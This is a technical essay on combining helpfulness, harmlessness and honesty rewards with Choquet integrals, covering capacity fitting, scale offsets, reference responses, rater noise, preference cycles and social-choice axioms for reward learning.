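| 30 | 29 | 464 | 1,073,741,822 | 16,106,127,360 |

The last column, n · 2ⁿ⁻¹, counts only the constraints for adding one objective to a group, which are sufficient. Comparing every group with all its subgroups would take 58,025 constraints for ten objectives. For 2-additive capacities, the positive form built from single scores, minimums and maximums is simpler still, because its n² coefficients only have to be non-negative. The fit stays convex.

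A general capacity can also fit noise very easily. With ten criteria, 252 possible items meet exactly five. For any selection of these items, a Choquet integral can give the selected items positive totals and the rest zero, by dividing the mass equally among the selected groups of five criteria. Fallah Tehrani and colleagues use this construction to prove that the flexibility of the Choquet integral grows almost as fast as 2ⁿ, where n is the number of criteria. A weighted sum of ten criteria with a threshold can split at most 11 items in every possible way.

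### Comparisons must cover different orders

Thousands of comparisons may still leave much of the capacity unknown. Suppose that helpfulness is the lowest score of every response in the data and honesty is the highest. Writing H, S and T for the scores, the integral is then

Ch = H + (S − H) · v(ST) + (T − S) · v(T)

If the three scores fall in the same order in every response, the Choquet reward depends on only two of the six capacity values, v(ST) and v(T). A weighted sum with weights 1 − v(ST), v(ST) − v(T) and v(T), from the lowest-scoring objective to the highest, gives each response the same total as the Choquet reward, so the comparisons can't show whether raters care about combinations of objectives. With n objectives, responses that share one order reveal at most n − 1 capacity values, one for each group of objectives left as the calculation removes the lowest-scoring objective at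 each step.

Three well-chosen orders are enough to cover all six values for three objectives. For ten objectives, a general capacity needs at least 252 orders, because there are 252 groups of five and each order passes through only one of them. A 2-additive capacity needs at least six orders, since each order reveals at most nine of its 54 values.

The phone example has such a gap because its three responses never use v(HS). Even if the comparisons had fixed the other five values exactly, v(HS) could be anything from 0.25 to 1. The interaction index could then range from 0.15 to 0.53 for helpfulness and harmlessness, and from +0.05 to −0.33 for harmlessness and honesty, so we couldn't tell from the data whether harmlessness and honesty are complements or substitutes on average.

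To learn v(HS), a developer needs responses that are useful and harmless but less honest, such as a practical answer that invents a source. One model's ordinary output may contain few of these. Before paying any raters, the developer can use the three reward scores to count how many responses have each ordering, and then write or generate the missing kinds.

### Neural versions

*Neural Representation and Learning of Hierarchical 2-additive Choquet Integrals* (Bresson, Cohen and colleagues, 2020) arranges small Choquet integrals in a tree that the designer fixes in advance. Each integral combines a few inputs and passes the result up the tree. Kazmierczak and colleagues write that the network's possible settings correspond exactly to the hierarchical 2-additive integrals for that tree.

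A tree of Choquet integrals has fewer free values to fit than a single integral. If a developer sorts thirty rubric criteria into six groups of five, each group's integral has 14 free values and the top one has 20, for a total of 104 instead of 464. However, criteria in different groups can then interact only through their groups' overall scores.

CHOQOLATE, an image classifier that Kazmierczak and colleagues published in September 2026, learns the groups itself. Its first layer turns scores for concepts such as "muzzle" or "license plate" into eight totals, and its second layer turns those into a score for each class. It ranked first in accuracy on two of four data sets and second on the other two. On the hardest, with 200 bird species, its accuracy averaged 34.2%, against 35.8% for the best alternative, but varied much less between runs (a standard deviation of 1.6 points against 12.3).

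The same network lets a developer remove a concept after training by setting all its weights to zero and rescaling the rest. On a set of bird photographs in which the background misleads classifiers, this raised accuracy on the worst-classified group from 46.5% to 68.3%, though with a standard deviation of about 10 points. A developer might remove a reward criterion in the same way if it turned out to measure response length.

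Its training method also has a cost for anyone who wants to read the weights. The softmax makes each coefficient's gradient proportional to its current size:

gradient = prediction error × coefficient × (input − integral)

A coefficient near zero therefore hardly moves, even when changing it would improve the predictions. This gives CHOQOLATE its short, readable groups, but an interaction that shrinks early in training may never grow back. The coefficients also aren't unique. Since min(H, S) + max(H, S) = H + S, putting 0.1 on both the minimum and the maximum is the same as putting 0.1 on each score. With three objectives, the convex fit is easy enough that a developer has little reason to accept coefficients that get stuck near zero.

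### A constant that changes the winner

All these methods assume that the scores share a common scale. In *Using Choquet integral in Machine Learning*, Bouyssou, Couceiro and colleagues define a common scale as one where the score on one criterion is at least as high as the score on another exactly when the decision maker considers the level on the first criterion at least as good as the level on the second.

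Bradley-Terry reward models don't provide such a scale, because their zero is arbitrary. Suppose that two developers train harmlessness models that predict every choice identically, but one model's scores are 5 points higher. A weighted sum with a weight of w₂ on harmlessness rises by 5w₂ for every response and keeps its winner. The Choquet integral doesn't:

| Added to harmlessness | A: full instructions | B: general advice | C: nearly a refusal |
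|---|---|---|---|
| −5 | 2.25 | 3.10 | **3.90** |
| 0 | 4.50 | **5.35** | 4.75 |
| +5 | **6.75** | 6.40 | 6.00 |

B wins only if the constant lies between −3 and 3.25. C wins below that range, and A wins above it. Raising A's harmlessness from 1 to 6 makes the instructions look balanced, although the raters' judgement of them hasn't changed.

Additive constants in the rewards cause problems only when they differ between objectives, and they can also differ between prompts. Wang, Nagpal and colleagues (2024) point out in *Transforming and Combining Rewards for Aligning Large Language Models* that adding any function of the prompt to a Bradley-Terry reward leaves its fit to the comparisons unchanged. Harmlessness scores could therefore be 5 points too high for questions about phones and 2 points too low for questions about medicine.

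Fitting the capacity to the shifted scores wouldn't expose the error. With 5 added to harmlessness, a mass of 0.25 on harmlessness and 0.75 on all three objectives together gives A 6.00, B 6.25 and C 5.25, so B wins again. The developer would identify the right winner on this prompt but misunderstand what raters value. On a prompt with a different constant, the same capacity might select the wrong response.

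The units of the scores also matter, because a Bradley-Terry score measures how strongly raters agree, and harmlessness scores may spread widely just because harm is easy to recognise. Doubling every harmlessness score in the phone example makes C win, with 7.25 against 6.40 for B. Halving only the weight on harmlessness would undo the doubling in a weighted sum, but in general no change of capacity undoes it in a Choquet integral, because the doubling has also changed the order of the scores.

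### Reference responses

Wang and colleagues remove the constant by scoring a reference response to the same prompt and subtracting its reward. If a reference response to the phone question scores 5 for harmlessness, then A, B and C score −4, 0 and +5 relative to it. Adding 5 to every harmlessness score, including the reference's, leaves these differences unchanged.

They then convert each difference into the probability that raters would prefer the response to the reference, take logarithms, and add up the objectives:

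u = Σᵢ log P(raters prefer the response to reference i on objective i)

The new reward equals the log probability that the response is good on every objective, if the judgements are independent given the prompt and response. One response might beat its references on two objectives with probabilities of 0.9 and 0.9, and another with 0.45 and 0.99. The sums of their raw rewards are equal, but the products of their probabilities are 0.81 and about 0.45, so the new reward is higher for the balanced response.

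A Choquet reward could use the same probabilities as its scores, so that 0.5 would mean "as good as the reference" on every objective. With all the mass on the full set, the two responses would get their lowest probabilities, 0.9 and 0.45, as their rewards.

The experiments provide the best evidence that a nonlinear reward needs a reference. When Wang and colleagues trained a small PaLM 2 model for helpfulness alone, the log-probability transformation with a fixed zero did worse than the raw reward. Subtracting the reference without the transformation changed nothing, because a constant cancels out of ordinary RLHF. Only combining the transformation with the subtraction improved on the raw reward.

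They also trained for helpfulness and harmlessness together, and compared this with weighted sums whose helpfulness weights ran from 0.1 to 0.9. They counted a response as a success if it beat the starting model's median on both objectives. The transformed reward did better than the best weighted sum at every level of KL divergence. This is a fairer test than the one for the Inada transformation, but the judge was a larger reward model trained on the same preference data, so it may share some errors with the reward models used in training. Part of the gain also came from exploiting those errors less. The advantage remained, however, when they picked the best of several samples from the starting model, where exploitation plays a smaller role.

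References let designers choose the zero point of each reward instead of leaving it arbitrary, but they still have to choose well. For harmlessness alone, Wang and colleagues used variations of "I can't answer that". For helpfulness, they sampled 64 responses per prompt and used them to estimate the 85th percentile of reward. When training for both objectives, they lowered the helpfulness reference to the 75th percentile. These percentiles depend on what the starting model can do. On a difficult question, a response at the 85th percentile may still be poor, yet it would count as equal to a perfectly safe refusal. An error in scoring a reference also shifts the reward of every response to that prompt, which brings back a smaller version of the original problem of an arbitrary zero point.

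### Normalising the scores

Many developers would normalise each objective. Min-max scaling, which CHOQOLATE uses for each concept, maps the lowest score to 0 and the highest to 1. Because outliers distort this scaling, Fallah Tehrani and colleagues use a less common method that replaces each score with the share of training examples at or below it.

Either method removes a constant that is the same for the whole data set, but not one that varies between prompts. Normalising within each prompt removes both, but can distort the scores badly. Here are the Choquet totals for the phone example after two kinds of normalisation across its three responses:

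| Treatment of each objective | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subtract the average of the three responses | −1.43 | **−0.42** | −0.78 |
| Map the lowest score to 0 and the highest to 1 | **0.55** | 0.33 | 0.40 |

Min-max scaling puts B last. B scored 6 for honesty and the others scored 7, and stretching that one-point gap over the whole scale gives B an honesty score of 0. Subtracting the average keeps B first without this stretching, since the average serves as a kind of reference response. The result still depends on which other responses the developer sampled.

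Equal normalised scores for harmlessness and helpfulness also needn't be equally good or bad, because normalisation only measures how a response compares with others in the data. If nearly all responses are perfectly harmless, a trivial lapse can put a response in the bottom 5% for harmlessness, while a response in the bottom 5% for helpfulness may be useless.

### Anchored rating scales

A developer could instead ask raters to score each objective on an absolute scale with defined levels. For example, 0 might mean an unacceptable response, 5 a satisfactory one and 10 an ideal one. The same definitions would apply to every prompt, and zero would have a meaning, as it does in OpenAI's safety score.

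The descriptions have to match across objectives as well as within them. "Satisfactory" harmlessness could mean that an answer adds nothing to what a thief already knows, or that no reasonable person would object to it, and the choice of definition changes every harmlessness score. Raters may also find it strange to judge whether a certain level of harmlessness is as good as a certain level of helpfulness, and they have more practice comparing whole responses.

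The developer could combine the two kinds of data by asking raters for anchored scores on a few responses per prompt. Those scores would set the constant in a Bradley-Terry model that learns everything else from comparisons. This would need far fewer absolute ratings than scoring every response, though any disagreement about the anchors would carry over to the other responses.

### Learning the scale with the capacity

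Overall preferences contain some information about the common scale. When helpfulness and harmlessness are complementary, an extra point of helpfulness is worth more while helpfulness is the lower score than after it passes harmlessness. If harmlessness is fixed at 3 and raters start to care less about extra helpfulness at 7, we can infer that a helpfulness of 7 is as good as a harmlessness of 3. Without interaction, the value of an extra point doesn't change where the scores cross, but then the integral is a weighted sum and doesn't need a common scale.

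Labreuche's *Construction of a Choquet integral and the value functions* (2011) shows how to recover both the scales and the capacity from a known overall evaluation, without assuming in advance that the criteria are comparable. The scales are unique up to an affine transformation (a choice of zero and unit). Comparisons give a developer less information than a complete evaluation of every possible response would.

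Bouyssou and colleagues show what a learned scale can explain. A dean compares four students by their marks out of 20:

| Mathematics | Statistics | Language | Dean's preference | Total with a learned scale |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 14 | 16 | 7 | | 12.4 |
| 14 | 15 | 8 | preferred to the student above | 12.8 |
| 9 | 16 | 7 | preferred to the student below | 12.4 |
| 9 | 15 | 8 | | 12.2 |

In each pair, one student has one more mark in statistics and the other has one more in language. On the original scale, the subjects rank in the same order for all four students, so any Choquet integral values this trade equally in both pairs and can't match the dean's choices. If a 14 in mathematics counts as 16 and the other marks stay the same, the order for the first two students differs from the order for the last two. A capacity of 0.6 for mathematics, for statistics and for the two together then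 gives the totals in the last column.

This flexibility makes the model hard to refute. With fixed scales, two comparisons on three criteria were enough to rule out every capacity. With free scales, the simplest counterexample that Bouyssou and colleagues found for three criteria takes eleven comparisons. They also prove that free scales can reproduce any consistent ranking of a finite list of options on two criteria, provided no option dominates another. Rescaling can also make an unsupported response win under a plain sum, as the Inada transformation did in the phone example. A good fit with free scales is therefore weak evidence that raters treat the objectives as complements.

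Learning the masses and the rescaling together also makes the problem non-convex, because the masses multiply the rescaled scores. Goujon and Labreuche (2013), in *Holistic Preference Learning with the Choquet Integral*, alternate between two linear problems, each designed to violate as few of the decision maker's preferences as possible. Such a procedure can stop at a solution that neither step improves, even if a better combination exists. Herin, Perny and Sokolovska (2024), in *Learning preference representations based on Choquet integrals for multicriteria decision making*, also learn the scale of each criterion as part of the model.

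For a language model, learning a separate constant for every prompt would take far too many comparisons. A developer could use reference responses to remove the prompt-specific constants and then learn one remaining offset per objective. With three objectives, only two offsets matter, because shifting all three scales by the same amount doesn't affect the comparisons. The developer could try a grid of values for those two, run the convex fit for each pair, and choose the pair that best predicts new comparisons. The test set would have to include comparisons between responses with different orders of scores, because an offset has no effect when all the responses being compared share the same order before and after it is applied. If several pairs of offsets predict equally well but select different responses, the comparisons haven't determined the offsets, and the developer needs more comparisons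 where the predictions disagree.

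## Raters whose trade-offs conflict

Fitting a capacity assumes that raters' choices follow a stable pattern. If the choices look inconsistent, a rater's trade-offs may depend on the rest of the response, their preferences may be circular, they may have answered carelessly, or different raters may want different things. A Choquet integral can represent the first of these but not circular preferences. Careless answers or disagreement between raters can easily produce a fit that shows a false preference for combinations of objectives.

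### A trade-off that reverses

Here are the Choquet totals of four invented responses, using the capacity from the phone example:

| Helpfulness | Harmlessness 6, honesty 3 | Harmlessness 3, honesty 6 |
|---|---|---|
| 9 | **5.55** | 4.95 |
| 1 | 2.55 | **2.85** |

The more harmless response wins when both are very helpful and the more honest one when both are nearly useless, with the switch at a helpfulness of 4. A rater could defend this by saying that a detailed answer can do real damage, while an answer with little content should at least be honest.

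No sum of separate functions of the three scores fits both choices. Suppose the reward is f(helpfulness) + g(harmlessness) + k(honesty), where the functions can have any shape. The two choices require

f(9) + g(6) + k(3) > f(9) + g(3) + k(6)

f(1) + g(3) + k(6) > f(1) + g(6) + k(3)

No sum of the form f + g + k can produce both preferences, because cancelling f(9) from one leaves g(6) + k(3) > g(3) + k(6), and cancelling f(1) from the other leaves the opposite. This rules out weighted sums, the Inada transformation, and products of powers of positive scores, which become sums when we take logarithms. A reversal is therefore better evidence of interaction than a preference for an unsupported response, which the Inada transformation can also produce.

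### Independence among responses with the same order

The proof relies on independence, the principle that if two options share a score, changing that shared score shouldn't change which option is better. Savage's sure-thing principle is the same requirement for choices under uncertainty. Schmeidler relaxed independence in 1989, and Chew and Wakker describe a relaxed version that applies only to comonotonic options, meaning options that put the outcomes in the same order. Two responses are comonotonic if ranking the objectives from lowest to highest score gives the same order for both.

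A Choquet integral satisfies the relaxed principle because it is a weighted sum within each order of the scores. The responses (9, 6, 3) and (9, 3, 6) have different orders, so their ranking may depend on helpfulness. But no capacity can rank (9, 6, 3) above (9, 5, 4) and also rank (7, 5, 4) above (7, 6, 3). All four have the same order, so each point of harmlessness adds v(HS) − v(H) to the total and each point of honesty adds 1 − v(HS).

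Schmeidler stated the axiom for mixtures. As *Hoping for the best while preparing for the worst* (2024) gives it, if f, g and h are pairwise comonotonic and α is between 0 and 1, then f is at least as good as g exactly when αf + (1 − α)h is at least as good as αg + (1 − α)h. *Anticomonotonicity for Preference Axioms* (2023) explains that the axiom is restricted to comonotonic options because mixing can act as a hedge. In the phone example, C (nearly a refusal) beats A (full instructions), but an equal blend of their scores beats C by 6.025 to 4.75. Full independence forbids this, because if C beats A, then an equal blend of C with itself, which is just C, must beat an equal blend of A and C.

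Wakker's trade-off consistency is a related axiom. If raising helpfulness from 2 to 4 makes up for the same loss elsewhere as raising it from 6 to 7, then these two improvements should count as equal in other comparisons too, including on other objectives. The comonotonic version requires this only while the order of the scores stays the same. *Choquet integral in decision analysis* (2016) shows that conditions of this kind imply a single utility function, and therefore a common scale, for all dimensions.

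### Experiments with money

Most tests of these axioms use gambles, with payoffs in place of scores. In rank-dependent theories, a payoff's weight can depend on its rank, as a score's weight can in a Choquet integral.

Wakker, Erev and Weber (1994) tested the relaxed axiom in *Comonotonic Independence*. People chose one gamble from each of 24 pairs, arranged in six sets of four. If the rank-dependent theory were right, their choices would fit comonotonic independence better than full independence. The choices didn't fit it better on general choice pairs, which surprised the researchers.

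Bernheim and Sprenger (2020), in *On the Empirical Validity of Cumulative Prospect Theory*, measured how the relative weights of payoffs change when their ranks change. An earlier draft, *Direct Tests of Cumulative Prospect Theory* (2019), reported changes between −3% and +3%, far smaller than the standard theory predicts. Bernheim and Sprenger suggest that people avoid complexity rather than weight payoffs by rank.

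*Entropic Decision Making* (2020) reports an experiment by Birnbaum on a condition that all rank-dependent models satisfy. About 52% of people made one choice, and 71% made another that conflicts with the first under this condition. Because 52% is close to an even split, this result alone is weak evidence against these models.

These experiments are a reason not to assume that people use rank-dependent weights. However, money payoffs differ from the qualities of an answer, and raters may care about balance between helpfulness and harmlessness for other reasons. Developers can test this directly. *Utility-Level-Dependent Ambiguity* (2026) points out that no single capacity fits if the same event gets different weights in different rank orders. With three objectives, the six possible orders give two measurements of each of six capacity values. For example, v(HS) is measured both when helpfulness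 is highest and harmlessness second and when the two are swapped. A developer could fit a separate weighted sum to the comparisons within each order, rescale its weights to add up to 1, and check whether the two measurements of each value agree.

### Preferences that run in a circle

If a rater prefers X to Y, Y to Z and Z to X, a reward would need R(X) > R(Y) > R(Z) > R(X) to match these preferences, which is impossible. A Choquet reward gives each response one number, as a weighted sum does, so neither can represent the cycle.

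A rater can produce a cycle by following a simple and fairly sensible rule, such as always choosing the response that is better on more objectives. Suppose the scores for helpfulness, harmlessness and honesty, in that order, are X = (8, 5, 2), Y = (5, 2, 8) and Z = (2, 8, 5). X beats Y on helpfulness and harmlessness, Y beats Z on helpfulness and honesty, and Z beats X on harmlessness and honesty.

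*Beyond Arrow* (2026) compared language models on measures such as accuracy, speed and output length, and found at least one cycle of this kind in 51 of the 57 subjects in the MMLU benchmark. The search covered many combinations of models and measures for each subject, so a typical comparison may still have no cycles.

Most measured cycle rates for individual judges come from AI systems. *LFQA-HP-1M* (2026), which covers long answers to questions, found cycles in 4.7% of cases for GPT-4o, 12.2% for Llama-4 and 15.3% for Gemini-2.5. Random choices would form a cycle in 25% of triples. *Diagnosing LLM Judge Reliability* (2026) found at least one cycle for 33–50% of the documents in a summarisation benchmark, but the cycles were concentrated in a few documents. In the worst case, 30.4% of triples were cyclic, which is above the 25% average for random choices.

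The rate of cyclic preferences is harder to measure in humans, because preference data sets rarely include one person's comparisons of all three pairs among three responses, and a ranked list can't contain a cycle.

*Transitivity Meets Cyclicity* (2026) describes a model that can represent cycles. It gives each response a vector and scores responses in pairs, and swapping the two reverses the sign of the score. In two dimensions, the score for (a, b) against (c, d) could be ad − bc. Three vectors of length 1, spaced 120 degrees apart, would each score 0.87 against the next, which the logistic formula converts to a 70% chance of winning. The model does not assign a reward to a single response, so it needs a different training method.

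### Noise within one rater

In *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) looked for people who had rated nearly the same thing twice in PRISM and PluriHarms, two sets of human ratings on 100-point scales. In PRISM, 20% of similar pairs rated by the same person had scores at least 15 points apart. One person rated the same reply to "Hello" three times, with scores of 10, 50 and 100.

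The PluriHarms figure was 36%, but in some of those pairs one prompt was more harmful than the other. Among pairs with the same meaning, 29% of the ratings differed by more than 15 points and 17% by more than 30. One rater assigned a harm score of 100 to one wording of a request for ways to override a nuclear reactor's safety controls, and 0 to another wording.

Raters who were more consistent also gave harm ratings about 13 points higher on average. Removing the inconsistent raters changed the majority's harm verdict on 18.6% of prompts. Ghafouri and colleagues conclude that the noise is biased towards permissive judgements. Part of the pattern may arise simply because someone who rates everything 100 is perfectly consistent. Ghafouri and colleagues acknowledge that nobody knows yet whether removing inconsistent raters improves a reward model.

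Noise can easily look like the reversal that a Choquet integral explains. Suppose a rater chooses the more harmless response 70% of the time, however helpful the two responses are. If we ask once at high helpfulness and once at low helpfulness, the two answers will conflict 42% of the time, 21% in each direction. With γ (the sharpness of choices) set to 1, the phone capacity predicts 37% in the direction shown in the table of reversals and 15% in the other. We should therefore compare the two directions instead of counting all reversals.

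An imbalance could still arise because raters choose more carefully when the responses are helpful. The clearest evidence against this explanation would be a group of raters who, over many repeated questions, choose the more harmless response more than half the time when helpfulness is high and less than half the time when it is low.

Since the extra values in a capacity can fit noise, a fair comparison with simpler rewards has four steps:

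1. Split the data by prompt, so that no prompt appears in both the training and test sets. Set aside some raters for testing as well.
2. Fit three rewards to the training set: a weighted sum, a sum of separate curves (one for each objective), and a Choquet integral. Choose any penalties without looking at the test set.
3. Compare the average of −log P on the test choices. The Choquet reward should beat the sum of curves, since beating only the weighted sum could mean that extra points lose value at high scores.
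4. Generate artificial choices from the fitted sum of curves and repeat the procedure many times. If the Choquet reward often wins by as much as it did on the real data, noise can explain its advantage.

Repeating questions gives an estimate of the highest accuracy a model can reach. If raters give the same answer twice 82% of the time, and their errors are independent, no model can predict more than 90% of their choices. The test set should also include reworded prompts, because a fitted model can become sensitive to wording and still do well on new prompts written in the same style.

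### Disagreement between raters

In *Diverging Preferences*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024) examined two data sets with several raters per comparison. After setting aside weak preferences and ties, they found that raters disagreed about which response was better in 39% of MultiPref comparisons and 24% of HelpSteer2 comparisons. On a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement, agreement was 0.27 for MultiPref and 0.39 for HelpSteer2.

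Most of these disagreements weren't about how to trade helpfulness against harmlessness. In the samples examined, length was a cause of 38% of MultiPref disagreements and 44% of HelpSteer2 ones, while the choice between complying and refusing was a cause of only 5% and 4%. Safety contributed to another 16% of the MultiPref disagreements. A developer who fits a capacity to such data may therefore be fitting tastes in length and formatting that the three scores don't measure.

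Judgements of safety also vary a lot between people. *Modeling Annotator Disagreement with Demographic-Aware Experts and Synthetic Perspectives* (2025) reports agreement of only 0.24 on a safety data set with 123 ratings per item. It also reports that raters' demographics explained little of the variation in that data set, so grouping raters by age or background wouldn't be enough to separate their trade-offs.

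Context may matter less than one would expect. In *Let Them Down Easy!* (Zheng, Hu and colleagues, 2025), 480 people evaluated 3,840 query-response pairs involving potentially harmful requests. Users' actual motives barely affected their reactions, but the style of the response affected them strongly. Giving general information without actionable details reduced negative perceptions by more than half compared with a flat refusal. Such answers resemble response B in the phone example, and the six reward models tested in the study undervalued them. The study shows that users like these answers, but it doesn't show that a weighted sum couldn't select them. Users' reactions may also differ from the views of people whom a harmful answer would affect.

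Averaging the raters' capacities won't resolve these differences. For a given response, the steps between sorted scores are the same for every rater, and the Choquet integral multiplies each step by a capacity value. The average of the raters' totals is therefore exactly the total under their average capacity. Suppose half the raters want both helpfulness and harmlessness, and the other half are satisfied with either:

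| Raters | v(H) and v(S) | Balanced response (5, 5) | Uneven response (9, 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Want both | 0.2 each | 5.0 | 2.6 |
| Accept either | 0.8 each | 5.0 | 7.4 |
| Average | 0.5 each | 5.0 | 5.0 |

Both groups have a strong preference, but the average capacity gives the responses equal scores. This capacity is also additive, so a developer who saw only the average would conclude that no rater cares how the criteria combine.

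A single comparison from each rater can't reveal this split, because an evenly divided population and an indifferent one give the same results. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (Halpern, Micha and colleagues, 2026) explains this problem and describes work showing that two comparisons per rater can be enough to identify the types of raters, under some assumptions about their preferences.

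The developer could then keep several rewards. *RLHF from Heterogeneous Feedback via Personalization and Preference Aggregation* (Park, Liu and colleagues, 2024) proposes learning a reward for each rater or cluster of raters, then using the rewards separately or combining them by an explicit rule. *Multi-Objective and Pluralist Human Alignment of AI Models* (Shapira, Xiong and Singh) describes a set of rewards in which, for each pair of responses, the share of rewards favoring a response matches the share of raters who prefer it. In the example above, two equally common capacities would preserve the 50–50 split. These methods preserve information about disagreement, but the developer still has to decide which response a user receives.

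### Majority votes

Taking a majority vote on each comparison can create a cycle even when every rater is consistent. Conitzer, Freedman and colleagues (2024), in *Social Choice Should Guide AI Alignment in Dealing with Diverse Human Feedback*, give an example with 23 voters:

| Voters | Ranking, best first |
|---|---|
| 4 | A, B, C |
| 4 | A, C, B |
| 9 | B, C, A |
| 4 | C, A, B |
| 2 | C, B, A |

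A beats B by 12 to 11, B beats C by 13 to 10, and C beats A by 15 to 8, so the majorities form a cycle. Three established voting rules produce three different winners. C wins under the Borda count, which gives two points for each first place and one for each second. A wins under instant-runoff voting, and B wins under ranked pairs, which drops the narrowest majority in the cycle.

Bradley-Terry training also amounts to a voting rule. Halpern and colleagues show that if each response can have any reward and the comparisons cover all pairs evenly, the fitted rewards rank responses by their Borda scores. Here, C has the highest score. The Borda rule favours responses that do reasonably well against many others, sometimes at the expense of ones that divide opinion.

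Cycles become more likely as the number of responses grows. *Statistical Impossibility and Possibility of Aligning LLMs with Human Preferences* (2025) proves this by dividing n responses into separate groups of three. If each group has a probability p of forming a cycle, the probability of at least one cycle is at least 1 − (1 − p)^⌊n/3⌋. For three raters with completely random rankings, p is 1/18, so 30 responses have at least a 44% chance of containing a cycle. Real raters agree more than random ones, which makes cycles less common.

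Nash learning from human feedback does not require choosing where to break a cycle. It looks for a policy whose responses raters would prefer to any other policy's at least half the time. In the example with 23 voters, this policy gives B with probability 7/11, A with probability 3/11 and C, the Borda winner, with probability 1/11. The drawback is that the response each user gets depends partly on chance.

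### The social-choice critique of Bradley-Terry

*Axioms for AI Alignment from Human Feedback* (Ge, Halpern and colleagues, 2024) tests reward learning against two requirements from voting theory. Pareto optimality among raters requires that a response every rater prefers to another gets the higher reward. Pairwise majority consistency requires the reward model to produce a ranking that agrees with the majority on every pair, if such a ranking exists and the model can produce it. The paper proves that a linear reward fitted with the Bradley-Terry formula can fail both requirements, even with complete data.

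A smaller example shows how unanimity can fail for a new response. Suppose two thirds of raters weight helpfulness at 0.6 and harmlessness at 0.4, and the rest swap these weights. All raters compare three responses that score (7, 2), (4, 5) and (1, 9) for helpfulness and harmlessness. The larger group ranks them in that order and the smaller group ranks them in reverse, so every comparison splits two to one and the best Bradley-Terry fit spaces the three rewards evenly. Helpfulness falls by 3 at each step, but harmlessness rises by 3 and then by 4, so a weighted sum can space the rewards evenly only if it gives harmlessness zero weight.

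Every rater prefers a new response that scores (3, 9) to the one that scores (4, 5), by 5.4 to 4.4 in the larger group and 6.6 to 4.6 in the smaller. The fitted reward ranks the new response lower because it is less helpful. A Choquet reward could produce the same error, since this weighted sum is one of several Choquet integrals that fit the three responses equally well. Ge and colleagues' result is stronger because the reversed pair in their proof is part of the training data.

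Using a reward model much more flexible than a linear one, as real systems do, isn't enough to guarantee unanimity. *Enforcing Axioms for AI Alignment under Loss-Based Rules* (Hollender and Kraiczy, 2026) shows that unanimity can still fail with polynomials of any fixed degree and with small neural networks of any fixed width. The paper finds that changing the comparison data is a better remedy. Under suitable assumptions, a linear reward respects unanimity if the comparisons point equally in all directions and have equal lengths, although it may still contradict majorities. The comparisons in the example above all trade helpfulness against harmlessness, so adding some in which both improve would help.

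Hollender and Kraiczy also treat helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness as the voters. A violation then means that a response can be better than another on all three and still get a lower reward. Neither a Choquet integral nor a weighted sum of the scores can cause this reversal by itself, but errors in the scores still can.

Nasipuri, Ray Chowdhury and Roy (2026), in *Axiom Satisfiability of Linear Rewards in Alignment*, used data from the Habermas Machine, an AI system for group deliberation, to measure how often a reward reverses a group's preferences. In each case, five people had ranked four statements. A linear Bradley-Terry reward reversed 2.2% of the unanimous preferences and 22.7% of the other majority preferences. Their alternative, which uses linear programming to reduce such reversals, reversed 0.4% and 1.7%. Both rewards were tested on the comparisons they were fitted to, so these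 rates don't show which would predict new preferences better.

Ge and colleagues propose another fix, Leximax Copeland. It ranks responses by how many others they beat in majority votes, but allows only rankings that a linear reward can produce without contradicting a unanimous preference. This satisfies both requirements if each rater's own ranking fits a linear reward. But the method enforces agreement with raters' stated choices, so it can't distinguish careless choices from careful ones.

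### Values without a common scale

A more basic objection is that helpfulness and harmlessness have no common unit, so developers shouldn't score them separately and then combine the scores. On this view, raters should judge which response is better overall by some broader standard, such as benefit to humanity.

The philosopher Ruth Chang distinguishes incommensurable values, which have no common unit of measure, from incomparable options, where no comparison holds between them. Values can be incommensurable even when the options are comparable. Most people can say that a polite refusal is better than instructions for a bomb without measuring helpfulness and harmlessness in the same unit.

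Raters who compare responses overall don't need an explicit common unit for helpfulness and harmlessness, but a reward model trained on their comparisons still trades one off against the other. When it gives a more helpful response and a more harmless one the same reward, it treats the gain in one quality as making up for the loss in the other. Scoring each quality separately makes this trade-off visible, so people can challenge it.

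The objection that two values have no common measure is more serious for a Choquet integral than for a weighted sum, because the integral needs both values on a common scale, while the sum needs only a rate for trading one against the other. One reply is that the scale can be specific to a purpose. Raters might agree that a given level of one value is as acceptable as a given level of the other in an answer to a stranger about a locked phone, even if they doubt that the values have a common measure in general.

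Developers could also leave some comparisons open. The three phone responses don't determine v(HS), and (9, 6, 3) scores higher than (9, 3, 6) only if v(HS) is above 0.55, so those responses alone give no reason to rank one above the other. A developer could keep the whole range of capacities and train only on comparisons that all of them rank the same way. The model would get no guidance on the remaining comparisons, which may include the most important ones.

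A developer can partly test whether raters find responses incomparable. Suppose raters split evenly between full instructions and a near-refusal. The developer then improves the instructions until 95% of raters prefer the new version to the old one. In the Bradley-Terry model, this improvement is worth about 3 points of reward, so 95% should also prefer the new instructions to the near-refusal. If raters still split evenly, the model cannot explain their choices with any reward that gives each response a single number, whether that number comes from a Choquet integral or a weighted sum. The cause could be incomparability or two groups of raters with firm and opposite views, and the developer would need to ask the same people more than once to tell which.
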